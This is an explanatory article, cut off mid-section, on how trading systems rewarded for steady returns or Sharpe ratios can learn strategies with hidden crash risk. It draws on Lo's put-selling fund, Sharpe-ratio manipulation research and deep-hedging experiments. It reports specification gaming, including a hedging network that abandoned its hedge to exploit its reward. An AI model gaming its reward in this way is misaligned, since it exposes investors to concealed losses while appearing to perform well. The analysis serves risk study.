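# Trading AI and hidden tail risk: how systems rewarded for steady returns can end up exposed to crashes

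## What is hidden tail risk, and how is a trading system trained?

Hidden tail risk is the risk of rare, very large losses that does not show up in an investment strategy's track record or in the measure people use to judge it. It is an old worry in fund management, where a manager can report small gains month after month and then lose most of the money at once. The same problem can arise in AI because developers now train trading systems to raise a numerical score, often profit or profit adjusted for risk. If the score is computed over ordinary times, the strategies that score highest can be the ones that later crash.

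### A worthless strategy with an excellent record

The following invented example uses monthly excess returns, meaning the strategy's return minus the return on a riskless deposit over the same month. In 99% of months, the excess return follows a bell curve with an average of 1% and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1%. In the other 1% of months, the strategy loses 99%. These crashes happen at random, with no warning in the months before.

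The expected excess return is 0.99 × 1% − 0.01 × 99%, which is zero, so an investor risks near-total loss and on average earns nothing for it. But the chance of five years without a crash is 0.99 to the power of 60, or about 55%, and a record of those years would contain only good months and mildly bad ones. The chance of ten years without a crash is 30%.

Investors commonly grade such a record by its Sharpe ratio, which is the average excess return divided by the standard deviation of the excess return. For a crash-free record of the example strategy, that is 1% divided by 1%, or 1 per month. The yearly ratio is √12 times as large, or about 3.5, because over twelve independent months the average grows twelvefold and the standard deviation only by √12. For comparison, *Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) put the Sharpe ratio of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, at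 0.98 for 1992 to 1999, which were very good years for shares.

When crashes are counted at their true frequency, the example strategy has a standard deviation of about 10% a month, a Sharpe ratio of zero and a skewness of about −9.7. Skewness measures how lopsided a set of returns is. It equals the average cubed distance from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation. A symmetrical bell curve has a skewness of zero, and many small gains with a few huge losses make it negative. The strategy's crash-free record has a skewness near zero, so even an investor who knows to check skewness would not detect the risk from it. Tail risk is the risk of losses from the far end of the distribution, and it is hidden here because none of the sixty observations comes from that end.

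Economists call this kind of sample a peso problem, after the Mexican peso market where they first noticed it. Lewis (1991), who credits the point to Kenneth Rogoff, describes a market that expects an abrupt policy change that doesn't come for some time. Over a short sample, the market's forecasts look systematically wrong, although they may have been sensible. The same thing happens with the example strategy, and the usual statistical safeguards make it worse. An analyst with sixty crash-free months of data would estimate an average excess return of 1% a month, with a standard error of about 0.13 percentage points, and would reject the true value of zero with very high confidence.

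### Selling puts

A trader can get close to this pattern by selling put options. A put is a contract that gives its buyer the right to sell a share at a fixed price, the strike, until a set date. The seller receives a fee, the premium, and must buy the share at the strike if the buyer asks. In an example from the *Investor Bulletin* on options by the SEC, the US securities regulator, a share trades at $72 and a put with a strike of $70 costs $2.20 a share, or $220 for a contract on 100 shares. If the share ends at $75, the put expires worthless and the seller keeps the $220. If the share falls to $60, the seller must pay $70 each for shares worth $60 and loses $780 after the premium. If the company goes bust and its shares become worthless, the seller loses $6,780, about 31 times the premium.

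Lo showed what a record built on such sales looks like by simulating a fund, Capital Decimation Partners, on real prices from January 1992 to December 1999. The fund only sold puts on the S&P 500, with strikes about 7% below the index's current level and no more than three months to expiry. It lost money in 6 of 96 months, returned 2,721% in total against 367% for the index, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.94. Its worst months were August and September 1998, when it lost 18.3% and 16.2%, but it more than made that back in October and November. The index never fell by more than 8.9% in a month during those eight years, so the record doesn't include a real crash.

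A second invented fund in the same article is more relevant to machines that learn. It traded only shares, buying more when the price fell and selling some when it rose. In one security, its holding went from 5,850 shares to 33,013 in the week the price dropped from $40.25 to $36.50. In the right amounts, such trades reproduce the gains and losses of someone who has sold a put. A trading system can therefore end up in effect selling crash insurance without trading options, and an investor reading its list of trades would see what looks like ordinary bargain hunting. Lo concluded that an investor can see every position without seeing the risk.

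Selling puts is not fraudulent in itself. Reinsurers also take on catastrophe risk as a business, and Lo points out that they know the loss profile and hold capital against it.

### How a trading system learns

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. Halperin, Kolm and Ritter (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the parts as they apply to investment. At each step the agent observes something about the market and its own account: prices, trading volumes, current holdings, perhaps news. It takes an action, such as buying, selling or changing the share of capital in each asset. It then receives a reward, a number that is typically the profit or loss on the step or a risk-adjusted figure such as the Sharpe ratio. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, and training adjusts the policy so as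 to raise the expected total reward,

E[R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …],

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

The E in that formula stands for an average, which is all the standard method maximises. The method doesn't limit the spread of outcomes or how bad the worst can be, so Halperin and colleagues call it risk-neutral and consider it often inadequate for finance, especially when the reward is plain profit. Suppose an agent decides each month how much capital to put into the example strategy. If it knows the true odds and its reward is profit, every allocation has an expected reward of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one. If the average return in ordinary months rises from 1% to 1.1%, the expected excess return becomes about 0.1% a month. The policy that maximises expected profit is then to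 invest all the capital every month, with a 1% chance each time of losing nearly all of it.

Unlike a robot, which can practise in a laboratory, a trading agent often learns offline, from a fixed file of historical data. Its training then includes only the crashes that happen to be in that file.

Many automated strategies involve no RL. A developer writes down a family of trading rules, such as "buy when the price is x% below its average over the last y days", and tests each combination of x and y on past prices, which is called a backtest. The developer then uses the rule with the best score. Picking the top score out of thousands still optimises for that score.

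Unlike a system trained to trade, a language model with a brokerage account has been trained on text and a wide range of tasks, usually without any reward for trading profit. Its trading strategy comes from a user's instructions and its own judgement. Such agents are now common. Robinhood (2026), a US retail broker, opened its platform to customers' own agents in May. One suggested use is to backtest a strategy of buying shares that have fallen too far, and then let the agent run it. Like Lo's second fund, this strategy buys after a fall, but whether it carries the same exposure depends on how much the agent buys as the price keeps dropping. By late September more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, and the company was starting to offer built-in agents to all of its roughly 29 million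 customers. Inskip (2026), in *Best Brokers for Agentic Trading*, found seven US brokers that let an AI agent draft or place orders in a live account. At one of them, Public, an agent can trade options unattended once the customer has approved the strategy.

These kinds of system overlap. Some researchers train language models by RL on market outcomes. *Trade-R1* (2026) describes one such method and treats the noisiness of market rewards as a problem in its own right. A language model can also write and backtest trading rules, which reintroduces the search for a top score.

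### Three routes to a hidden crash

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, is behaviour that satisfies the literal statement of an objective without achieving what its designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a case in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

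Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, since the algorithm did what it was rewarded for. A similar mismatch arises in trading when an investor wants lasting wealth but the developer rewards a smooth record, which the example strategy produces. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms, warns in its oversight report for 2026 that badly designed reward functions could lead AI agents to make decisions that harm investors or markets. Srivastava and Aryan (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading*, similarly criticise rewards that consist of the Sharpe ratio or cumulative return alone. These warnings describe what could happen. They leave open whether optimising a record of ordinary times pushes learning systems toward strategies like the example, and whether anyone could tell if it had.

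A system can get there by three routes, and they call for different remedies.

The reward may favour crash risk even if the agent has the exact odds. If a developer gives the agent a point for every winning month and subtracts one for every losing month, the example strategy scores well because it wins in about 83% of months, crashes included. More data would not help, because the agent loses one point whether the loss is 0.1% or 99%. The Sharpe ratio is much less crude, and it is zero for the example strategy at the true odds. But among strategies with positive average returns, its formula can still favour those that combine small steady gains with rare large losses.

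In other cases the reward would work if the training data included a crash, but it doesn't. An agent trained on sixty good months of the example strategy will learn to use it as much as possible, whether its reward is profit or the Sharpe ratio. Collecting enough real data can take centuries. Estimating the probability p of a rare event with a standard error s takes p(1 − p)/s² observations, and Lo calculated that an event with a 5% chance each year needs 475 years of data for a standard error of one percentage point. Simulated data can help only if the simulator includes realistic crashes. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and Hull (2026) trained an RL agent to hedge options, once on historical prices and again in simulated markets. The agent trained on historical prices learned a tilt in its hedging that disappeared when it was trained on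 geometric Brownian motion, a textbook model in which prices never jump. On data from 2018 to 2023, the historically trained agent cut the average loss in the worst cases by 3.1% compared with a standard hedging rule. The paper acknowledges that this is a small gain over a single period, but it suggests that what an agent learns about tail risk depends on the market it trained in.

The remaining possibility is that the data include the crash and the agent's reward accounts for it, but the measure that managers or supervisors use to limit risk leaves it out. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio exceeds with only a stated small probability, typically 5%. With every probability known, the example strategy's monthly 5% VaR is about 0.75% of capital. The crash is about 130 times larger, but VaR leaves it out because it happens in only 1% of months. The strategy would therefore pass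 a VaR limit of 2%. Its conditional Value-at-Risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst 5% of months, is about 21% of capital.

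## Why does a high Sharpe ratio favour strategies that crash?

The example strategy earns nothing on average, so an agent that knew the true odds and maximised the Sharpe ratio would not use it. But people usually pay more for crash protection than it costs on average to provide, so bearing crash risk is usually profitable on average. *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios* (Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues, 2002) derives the payoff with the highest possible Sharpe ratio when a trader can buy and sell such protection at market prices. In a textbook market, that payoff gives up large gains and takes very large losses in crashes, even if the trader knows exactly how likely a crash is.

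### What a dollar costs in a crash

A contract might pay $1 if the market crashes this year and nothing otherwise. If it costs 15 cents and a crash has a 5% chance, its price per unit of probability is 0.15 / 0.05, or 3. Economists call this number the stochastic discount factor, m, and it has a value for every possible state of the world. It tends to be low in booms and high in crashes, because people are poorer in a crash and value an extra dollar more.

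The table shows an invented market with three possible outcomes and an interest rate of zero. The last two columns give the return on a share index and the return with the highest Sharpe ratio anyone can build from the three contracts, scaled to have the same average as the index.

| Outcome for the year | Probability | Price of $1 paid only then | m | Index | Highest-Sharpe payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
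| Crash | 5% | $0.15 | 3 | −30% | −44% |
| Ordinary year | 70% | $0.70 | 1 | 0% | +6% |
| Boom | 25% | $0.15 | 0.6 | +30% | +16% |

The index and the other payoff both average 6% a year. The index has a standard deviation of 15.3%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.39 and a slightly positive skewness of 0.3. The other payoff has a standard deviation of 12.2%, a Sharpe ratio of 0.49 and a skewness of −3.3.

A trader with $100 in the index can move from one column of the table to the other by promising to pay someone $20 in a crash or a boom. That promise sells for $6 at the table's prices. The trader pays out $20 in 30% of years, or $6 a year on average, so the sale adds nothing to expected profit. It raises the Sharpe ratio only because it brings returns in most years closer to the average, in exchange for a larger loss in a crash.

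### Deriving the best payoff

Let x be a strategy's excess return. An investor can earn it with borrowed money, so it costs nothing to set up, and its market value must be zero. The value of any payoff is the average of m times the payoff, which gives

E[mx] = 0.

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so E[m]E[x] + Cov(m, x) = 0. The covariance is in turn the correlation ρ between m and x multiplied by their two standard deviations, σ(m) and σ(x). Rearranging gives

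E[x] / σ(x) = −ρ × σ(m) / E[m].

The left side is the Sharpe ratio. A correlation can't go below −1, so no strategy can have a ratio above σ(m) / E[m], the standard deviation of m divided by its mean. A strategy reaches that maximum, S\*, only if x moves exactly opposite to m, which means that x is a constant minus a positive multiple of m. For a chosen average return x̄, the payoff is

x\* = x̄ + (x̄ / S\*²) × (1 − m / E[m]).

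In the invented market, E[m] is 1 and σ(m) is 0.49, so σ(m)/E[m] equals the ratio in the example. Any x̄ above zero gives the same ratio, because doubling the position doubles both the average and the standard deviation.

x\* has an upper limit because m can't be negative, but it has no lower limit if m can rise without bound as crashes get deeper.

A strategy can have a high Sharpe ratio and still be exposed to a crash, even though the standard deviation penalises large losses. Because deviations are squared, each further dollar of loss in a state adds more to the penalty the further that state's return already lies below the average. The trader gains by selling protection against a state until the added penalty offsets the price received. Protection against a crash fetches the highest price, so the strategy's largest losses come in a crash.

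The standard deviation also penalises large gains. Goetzmann and colleagues calculated that a fund with a monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.6 could raise that ratio by discarding any return more than 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Biagini and Pınar (2012), in *The best gain-loss ratio is a poor performance measure*, note more generally that the Sharpe ratio is not monotone, meaning that a payoff that is never worse than another and sometimes better can get a lower score.

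### How much the ratio rises

To quantify the result, Goetzmann and colleagues assumed that the logarithm of the index's value follows a bell curve and that options trade at the prices given by the Black–Scholes formula, the standard pricing model. In their main example, the index has an expected return of 15%, a volatility of 15% and a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.631, and the interest rate is 5%. The highest possible ratio is 0.748. A manager who holds the index and sells 0.843 call options per unit, with a strike 1% above the starting price, reaches 0.731. A call is the right to buy at the strike, so selling one gives away gains above it. Selling 2.58 puts with a strike 12% below the starting price and 0.77 calls with a strike 12% above it raises the ratio to 0.743, achieving 96% of the possible improvement over the index alone.

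The version with a single call also amounts to selling crash insurance, though it doesn't look like it, because holding a share and selling a call on it produces the same payoff as holding cash and selling a put. According to the paper, a manager could instead sell 5.36 puts at the same strike and get an identical Sharpe ratio.

The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio beats the index when the market falls slightly or rises by up to about 25%, and does worse outside that range. If the index falls by 20% over the year, the paper's formula gives an excess return of about −25% for the index and about −48% for the portfolio. If the index falls by 30%, the portfolio loses more than all its capital, unless the manager scales it down. The portfolio's skewness over a year is −2.66, compared with +0.46 for the index.

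The improvement is modest for risk of this kind. The S&P 500 had a yearly ratio of 0.450 from 1926 to 2000, and the paper puts the maximum at 0.474 if returns follow a bell curve. The improvement is smaller still when the options last a month and the ratio uses monthly returns, with the ratio rising from 0.192 to 0.194 in the main example. Over a year, with a volatility of 20%, the improvement makes the manager appear to earn about 1.4 percentage points more than the index. The paper calls this outperformance "apparent" because the manager has no skill and the options are fairly priced.

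Ingersoll and Welch (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, found that gaming can substantially affect popular measures even when trading is expensive, though they also showed that a measure immune to gaming can exist. Several measures closely related to the Sharpe ratio have the same problem. The information ratio, which measures return relative to a benchmark, has the same maximum in the 2002 analysis. *performance maximization* derives the strategy with the highest alpha (return beyond what market exposure explains) for a given level of risk, and that strategy also consists of holding the benchmark and selling options on it.

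Some shares carry this exposure by themselves. Goetzmann and colleagues cite earlier research that found certain US shares, mostly those of small companies, behaved as if their owners had sold a put on the market.

### When the best payoff does not crash

Maximising the Sharpe ratio doesn't lead to crash risk in every market, and in some it would protect an investor from the worst crashes. The result depends on how m behaves in the tail. In one case in the 2002 paper, index returns follow a log-Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve, and m stops rising once the market has fallen past a certain point. A claim on a catastrophic fall then costs no more per unit of probability than a claim on a moderate one, so the payoff with the highest Sharpe ratio has a floor as well as a cap. With the expected return, volatility and interest rate of the main example, the floor is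 an excess return of about −12%, however far the index falls.

*Stochastic arbitrage with market index options* (2022) reviews research in which m, as estimated from S&P 500 options, does not fall steadily as the market return rises. Its own method chooses portfolios that gain when the index falls moderately and lose when it rises moderately. These portfolios are not designed to maximise the Sharpe ratio, but they suggest that selling protection against every kind of fall may be a poor way to exploit real option prices, even if selling protection against severe falls is profitable.

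On the other hand, assuming fair Black–Scholes prices probably understates the incentive. *Option Strategies* cites studies in which sellers of S&P 500 puts earned unusually high returns for the risk, at least by the usual measures of risk. If the premium is larger than in the model, collecting it raises the Sharpe ratio more.

### Gaming a finite record

So far, "Sharpe ratio" has meant the ratio calculated from the true odds. In practice, investors judge a fund on a finite record, and developers may score an agent on a finite number of training episodes, which makes the ratio much easier to inflate.

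Suppose a developer rewards an agent with the Sharpe ratio of each five-year episode, in a simulator where crashes occur at their true frequency. If the agent uses the example strategy, about 55% of episodes contain no crash and score around 3.5 in yearly terms. An episode with one crash scores only slightly negative, about −0.2, because the crash raises the standard deviation as well as lowering the average. The expected score is roughly 1.8, even though the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero. Running more episodes wouldn't help, since the error comes from averaging the ratios instead of calculating one ratio from all the returns together.

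Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, describes an extreme version from the 2007 article. A manager sells one out-of-the-money option, which pays nothing unless the market moves past a strike price some distance away, and keeps everything else in riskless assets. If the option expires worthless, the manager has a positive return with no variation, so the Sharpe ratio is infinite. Because there is some chance of this happening, the expected ratio is infinite too.

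A manager can also adjust the amount of risk as the record builds up. Goetzmann and colleagues consider someone partway through a measurement period with an average excess return so far of x̄ₕ and a Sharpe ratio so far of Sₕ. To get the highest ratio for the whole period, the manager should hold the best payoff from then on and aim for an average return of

x̄ₕ × (1 + 1/Sₕ²) / (1 + 1/S\*²).

If the past Sharpe ratio equals the best achievable one, S\*, the manager should aim for the same return as before. The target falls after good luck and rises after a disappointing start. Suppose S\* is 0.6 and past volatility was 15%. A manager who has averaged 14% should aim for about 8%, while one who has averaged 2% should aim for about 30%, which takes far more leverage (borrowing to take a larger position). If the average so far is negative, more leverage always raises the ratio based on expected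 returns. If the losses came in the first 40% of the period, the manager could still reach a ratio of about 0.43 for the whole period.

The standard deviation measures distance from the average of the whole record, so after a lucky start, a manager who takes as much risk as before adds unneeded variation. Rácz also describes the trick of moving everything into riskless deposits, but this goes too far by this formula, because it lowers the average and usually widens the gap between the two halves of the record.

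The lucky and the unlucky manager face the same market, so none of this serves investors. An RL agent could learn the same policy if its reward is the Sharpe ratio for a whole episode and it can observe its own results so far. Evidence on whether human managers do this is mixed. Goetzmann and colleagues cite one study in which mutual funds increased their risk after a poor first half of the year, and another that disputes the finding using daily data.

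### Capital Decimation Partners

Lo tested a hypothetical put-selling fund, Capital Decimation Partners, on prices from the 1990s. The fund started with $10 million, and each month it could sell as many puts as its capital would support, given the exchange's margin requirement (the deposit a seller must keep against possible losses) and a further allowance for collateral.

The fund made its first trade on 20 December 1991, when the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 put contracts with a strike of 360, expiring in March, and collected about $1.06 million. By 17 January the index had risen to 419 and the price of the puts had dropped from $4.625 to $1.125. The fund booked a profit of $805,000, or 8.1% in four weeks. It finished 1992 up 46.9%, against 14.0% for the index.

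Over all eight years the fund averaged 3.7% a month with a standard deviation of 5.8%, while the index averaged 1.4% with a standard deviation of 3.6%. The fund made money every calendar year, including 1994, when it gained 33.6% and the index fell by 1.6%. It lost almost a third of its capital in August and September 1998, while the index fell by 14%. The fund then gained 27.0% in October and 22.8% in November.

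If the S&P 500 had ended at 312 in March 1992, 19% below its December level, the payouts on that first batch of puts would have used up the premium and the entire $10 million. A fall of about that size had happened before, when the index lost about 20% in a single day in October 1987. The economist James Hamilton, writing on the blog Econbrowser, points out that the fund kept putting its gains into bigger bets, so a large enough fall would eventually wipe it out, making its long-run return −100%.

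The fund's Sharpe ratio of 1.94 is too high for the 2002 theory to explain on its own. The index had a ratio of 0.98 over the same years, and Goetzmann and colleagues calculate that, when returns follow a bell curve, options can raise a yearly ratio of 1.00 only to 1.31. Something outside the model must explain the rest. Put buyers may have paid more than the textbook price, or the fund may have been lucky that no severe crash occurred, but eight years is too short a period to tell how much each contributed.

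The record matters to automated allocators as well as to people. Lo warns that an institution that divides its money among funds based on their standard deviations can end up giving an unusually large share to funds like this one, because their returns vary little in ordinary times.

### Rewarding profit, or counting only losses

A developer could reward raw profit instead of the Sharpe ratio. This removes the penalty on volatility, so the system no longer has a reason to prefer smooth returns. In the invented three-outcome market, a trader who can't borrow and wants the highest expected profit should spend everything on boom contracts, which cost 15 cents and pay $1 a quarter of the time, for an expected return of 67%. The risk is enormous, but it is easy to see because the trader loses everything in three years out of four.

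Margin trading can reverse this. A trader who sells $1 of crash protection collects 15 cents and pays out 5 cents on average. If the broker requires a deposit of only 10 cents, the expected profit is 100% of the deposit, and selling crash protection beats buying boom contracts. Rewarding profit therefore favours crash risk when the rules let a trader take on a lot of it with little capital.

Paying human managers a share of profits has a related weakness. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* proves that unskilled managers can game every fee scheme meant to reward superior performance and capture a sizable part of the fees. This holds even if investors postpone payment, claw back bonuses or penalize bad results.

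Another option is to count only downside volatility. The Sortino ratio divides average excess return by the typical size of the shortfalls below a target, and *Optimal allocation using the Sortino ratio* (2020) presents it as a remedy for the Sharpe ratio's trouble with lopsided returns. With a target of zero, it reverses the ranking of the two payoffs in the table, giving the index 0.89 and the highest-Sharpe payoff 0.61. The payoff that maximises the Sortino ratio in that market returns −3.6% in ordinary years, +38.4% in booms and −21.6% in crashes. This is an improvement, because the crash loss is less than half that of the highest-Sharpe payoff and smaller than the index's. The largest loss still comes in crashes, because protection is most expensive there.

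Biagini and Pınar show that the gain-loss ratio, which divides the average gain by the average loss, has no maximum in a Black–Scholes market. A trader can raise it without limit by buying contracts that pay a fixed sum in ever larger booms, or by selling contracts that pay a fixed sum in ever deeper crashes. In the main example of the 2002 paper, a contract that pays only if the index at least halves within a year costs more than 30 times its expected payout, ignoring interest. The chance of such a fall in that model is below one in ten million, so the score depends on probabilities that nobody could check. The Omega ratio compares gains and losses around a chosen threshold, and *Omega and Sharpe ratio* (2019) similarly reports that maximising it in continuous time leads to excessive risk-taking.

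Over a period without a crash, the example strategy would have a monthly Sortino ratio of about 3.6, which looks even better than its Sharpe ratio of 1.

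## What do reinforcement-learning trading agents learn from their rewards?

An RL agent can learn a crash-prone strategy only if it can trade the instruments the strategy needs and its training makes the strategy look good. Researchers have tried many rewards on trading agents, but most of these agents decide only how much of a share, fund or cryptocurrency to hold. Few experiments therefore show what an agent would do if it could sell crash insurance directly. The most informative experiments involve agents that hedge or trade options.

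### Profit and log profit

The simplest reward is the change in the account's value at each step. Some developers instead use the change in the logarithm of that value, which makes large losses count for more. If an agent puts everything into the example strategy, its log reward is about +0.01 in an ordinary month and −4.6 in a 99% crash. At the true odds of a crash, the log reward averages about −0.036 a month, so the agent would do better to stay out. With plain profit as the reward, investing and staying out have the same average reward. If the training data contain no crash, the log reward also leads the agent to invest everything.

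Duong and Huynh (2026) warn in *PPO-HRAP* that an agent rewarded only for profit on a rising share index can end up fully invested almost regardless of conditions. But across five training runs in their own experiments, a profit-only agent with a different learning algorithm had a higher average Sharpe ratio and smaller drawdowns (falls from the account's previous peak) than their risk-penalised design, although it earned less.

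### The differential Sharpe ratio

RL works best with a reward at every step, but a Sharpe ratio describes a whole record. Moody and Saffell dealt with this in the late 1990s by introducing the differential Sharpe ratio, which measures how much the latest return changes a running Sharpe ratio. The method keeps two running averages, A for returns and B for squared returns, and updates them after each new return R:

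A ← A + η(R − A)

B ← B + η(R² − B)

The small number η sets how quickly old returns fade from the averages. The running Sharpe ratio is A / √(B − A²). Its rate of change with respect to η, taken at η = 0, gives the reward for the step:

D = [B(R − A) − ½A(R² − B)] / (B − A²)^(3/2)

Here A and B have their values from before the update. The effect of a slightly higher return on the reward is

dD/dR = (B − A × R) / (B − A²)^(3/2).

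The denominator doesn't depend on R, so the marginal reward is proportional to B − A × R. If A is positive, the marginal reward reaches zero when R equals B/A, and any further gain lowers the reward.

Suppose the example strategy has gone a long time without a crash. In percentage points, A is 1 and B is 2 (the squared average plus the variance), so the turning point is a monthly return of 2%. A 3% gain earns the same reward as a 1% gain, and a 4% gain earns the same as a month at zero. The highest possible reward for a month is 1, while a 99% crash earns about −5,100.

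An agent that meets even one such crash in training therefore gets a very strong signal against the strategy. If it never meets one, the reward doesn't penalize crash risk, while the penalty on gains above 2% applies in about one month in six. An agent that could trade options would then raise its reward by selling the right to its largest gains and by selling protection against crashes that never happen in its data. If crashes occur in training at their true frequency, the incentive is weaker but remains as long as crash protection sells for more than it pays out on average.

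A crash also changes the rewards that follow it. With η at 0.01, a 99% loss takes A from 1 to 0 and B from 2 to about 100. The next month's reward is then a tenth of that month's return in percentage points, so for a while the agent maximises something close to plain profit.

Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2021) consider the penalty on large gains undesirable and replace the ratio with a quadratic utility, which is the average return minus a multiple of the variance. A large enough gain still lowers this score, but the developer's choice of risk aversion helps set how large the gain must be.

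Other researchers have instead optimised the Sharpe ratio more exactly. In *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024), agents traded eleven S&P 500 sector indices on data from 2006 to 2021. Agents trained on the exact ratio clearly beat those trained on the differential Sharpe ratio in the training years, but overfitting made the advantage unreliable in later years.

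### Drawdown penalties and composite rewards

A common response is to add a penalty for drawdowns. In *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments*, Abbade and Costa (2026) started from the differential Sharpe ratio and subtracted a multiple of the squared increase in drawdown. They then tuned their agents' settings, including the weight of this penalty, for the highest Sharpe ratio on data held out of training. They found that tuning could raise the Sharpe ratio while deepening drawdowns. Selecting agents this way can therefore undo the protection that the penalty was supposed to add.

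Duong and Huynh's reward is the log return minus penalties for deeper drawdowns, for turnover and for straying from a target level of investment. The drawdown penalty depends on the VIX, an index of the volatility priced into S&P 500 options. With the published settings, the penalty doubles when the VIX is two standard deviations above its average for the past year, halves when the VIX is one standard deviation below, and disappears at two below. The reward therefore penalizes new losses least in calm markets, when selling crash insurance looks safest.

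On data from 2020 to 2022, Duong and Huynh's agent had a maximum drawdown of 18.5%, compared with 34.1% for holding the index fund throughout. That period includes the Covid crash, so the test is reasonably severe. But a hand-written rule based on price trends and the VIX supplied 60% of each position and the network supplied 40%, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of the reward alone.

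Srivastava and colleagues propose replacing single-measure rewards with a weighted sum of four terms:

- the annualised return
- minus the downside deviation, the measure of losses in the Sortino ratio
- the return above a benchmark, divided by beta
- the Treynor ratio, which is the excess return divided by beta

Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market. In a crash-free record of the example strategy, beta would be close to zero if the monthly returns are independent of the market, so the last two terms could become enormous. The downside deviation would also be small, at about 0.27% a month. Srivastava and colleagues keep the score bounded by assuming that beta stays away from zero, with a typical lower limit of 0.3. That is reasonable for an ordinary share portfolio but not for a strategy whose exposure appears only in a crash, so adding more terms would make the score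 more misleading in this case.

### A hedging agent that stopped hedging

The clearest experimental evidence that a reward can push an agent toward hidden tail risk comes from hedging. A bank that has sold a call option loses money if the share price rises. In delta hedging, the standard protection, the bank holds a number of shares equal to the option's delta. Delta is the amount the option's value changes when the share price moves by a dollar. Deep hedging replaces this formula with a neural network that learns how many shares to hold.

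Horikawa and Nakagawa had argued that, in certain idealised markets, such a network combines the delta hedge with a speculative trade that exploits the risk measure in its reward. In *Is the Difference between Deep Hedging and Delta Hedging a Statistical Arbitrage?*, François, Gauthier and colleagues (2024) checked whether this also happens in a more realistic simulated market, where volatility varied over time and returns matched those of the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2020.

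The network started with a sold call option on a $100 share. The option had a strike price of $100, 63 trading days to expiry and a price of $3.16. Each day the network could change its shareholding and borrow up to $100, but it couldn't trade options. The researchers trained it on 400,000 simulated price paths and tested it on another 100,000.

The network was rewarded for minimising the CVaR of the final hedging error at one of eight levels. In the paper's convention, CVaR at 95% is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes, and CVaR at 1% is the average over the worst 99%, which is nearly the average profit with the sign reversed. The researchers subtracted the delta hedge from the network's shareholding and treated the difference, the overlay, as a separate trade. The table gives the overlay's results in dollars.

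| CVaR level | Outcomes the reward counts | Overlay's average profit | Overlay's average result in the same share of its worst cases | Rank correlation of network's holding with delta hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Worst 99% | 1.37 | +1.31 | −0.27 |
| 5% | Worst 95% | 1.37 | +1.17 | −0.27 |
| 10% | Worst 90% | 1.37 | +1.04 | −0.27 |
| 20% | Worst 80% | 1.37 | +0.81 | −0.27 |
| 50% | Worst 50% | 1.37 | −0.07 | −0.27 |
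| 85% | Worst 15% | −0.04 | −1.21 | 0.94 |
| 90% | Worst 10% | −0.23 | −1.60 | 0.96 |
| 95% | Worst 5% | −0.37 | −2.12 | 0.97 |

At every level up to 50%, the network abandoned the hedge. Its overlay earned an average of $1.37, or 43% of the option's price, but with a very fat left tail, meaning extreme losses were possible. At 85% and above, the network stayed close to the delta hedge and improved on it slightly. The overlay then lost a little on average in exchange for lower risk. The study did not test any level between 50% and 85%, so it is unclear where the behaviour changes.

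The simulator supplied plenty of bad outcomes, but the reward gave them too little weight relative to the gains, so more data would not have helped. At 50%, the overlay did not meet the formal definition of a statistical arbitrage, which is a trade that costs nothing to set up and is safer than doing nothing under the chosen measure. François and colleagues therefore doubt that removing only formal arbitrages from a simulator is enough to prevent speculation.

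The network traded only the share and cash, but it may have ended up with the payoff of a sold put. The borrowing limit let it hold about 1.03 shares at the start, and holding the maximum throughout would explain why the average profit was almost identical at five different levels. One share minus the delta hedge for a call has roughly the payoff of a sold put, with a small gain if the price rises and growing losses as it falls. This is an inference from the published statistics, not a finding of the study. If this is right, the network did much the same as Lo's second invented fund, which sold crash insurance without trading any options.

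The same group's next test, in *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (François, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025), had a different result. The agent had to hedge a sold straddle (a call and a put with the same strike), which loses money if the price moves far in either direction. It could trade the share and a longer-dated call, in a simulator that modelled option prices across strikes and expiry dates. Its position in the call had almost no correlation with the risk premium in the call's price (between −0.001 and −0.006), and its departures from a standard hedge showed no sign that it was adding trades to seek profit.

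This does not contradict the 2024 result, because the rewards were different. The agents in the later study minimised squared errors, squared losses or CVaR at 95%, all of which put heavy weight on bad outcomes. To discourage speculation, the researchers also penalised the agents during training for falling behind the sold straddle by more than the hedge's starting value. They didn't test the low CVaR levels at which the earlier network had stopped hedging. The agents learned to buy fewer options early on, which saved some of the premium, but when trading was free their CVaR was still only 0.51, compared with 1.93 for the standard hedge.

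Training on real prices can even push an agent toward crash protection. The agent that Chen and colleagues trained on historical S&P 500 data held positions that would gain from further price falls, and this tilt was strongest after prices had already dropped. In *Deep Hedging with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that adjusted a hedging overlay kept its maximum drawdown under 3% on data from 2020 onward, including the Covid crash, with a modest Sharpe ratio of 0.50. So hedging agents don't drift toward tail risk as a rule. Whether CVaR training is a dependable remedy is a separate question.

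### Agents that trade options for profit

An agent that trades options for profit can sell crash insurance directly. In *MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios*, Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski (2026) instead used a fixed rule to sell S&P 500 straddles with about 20 trading days to expiry. The agent could only decide whether to keep or close each position, every half hour after a minimum of two days.

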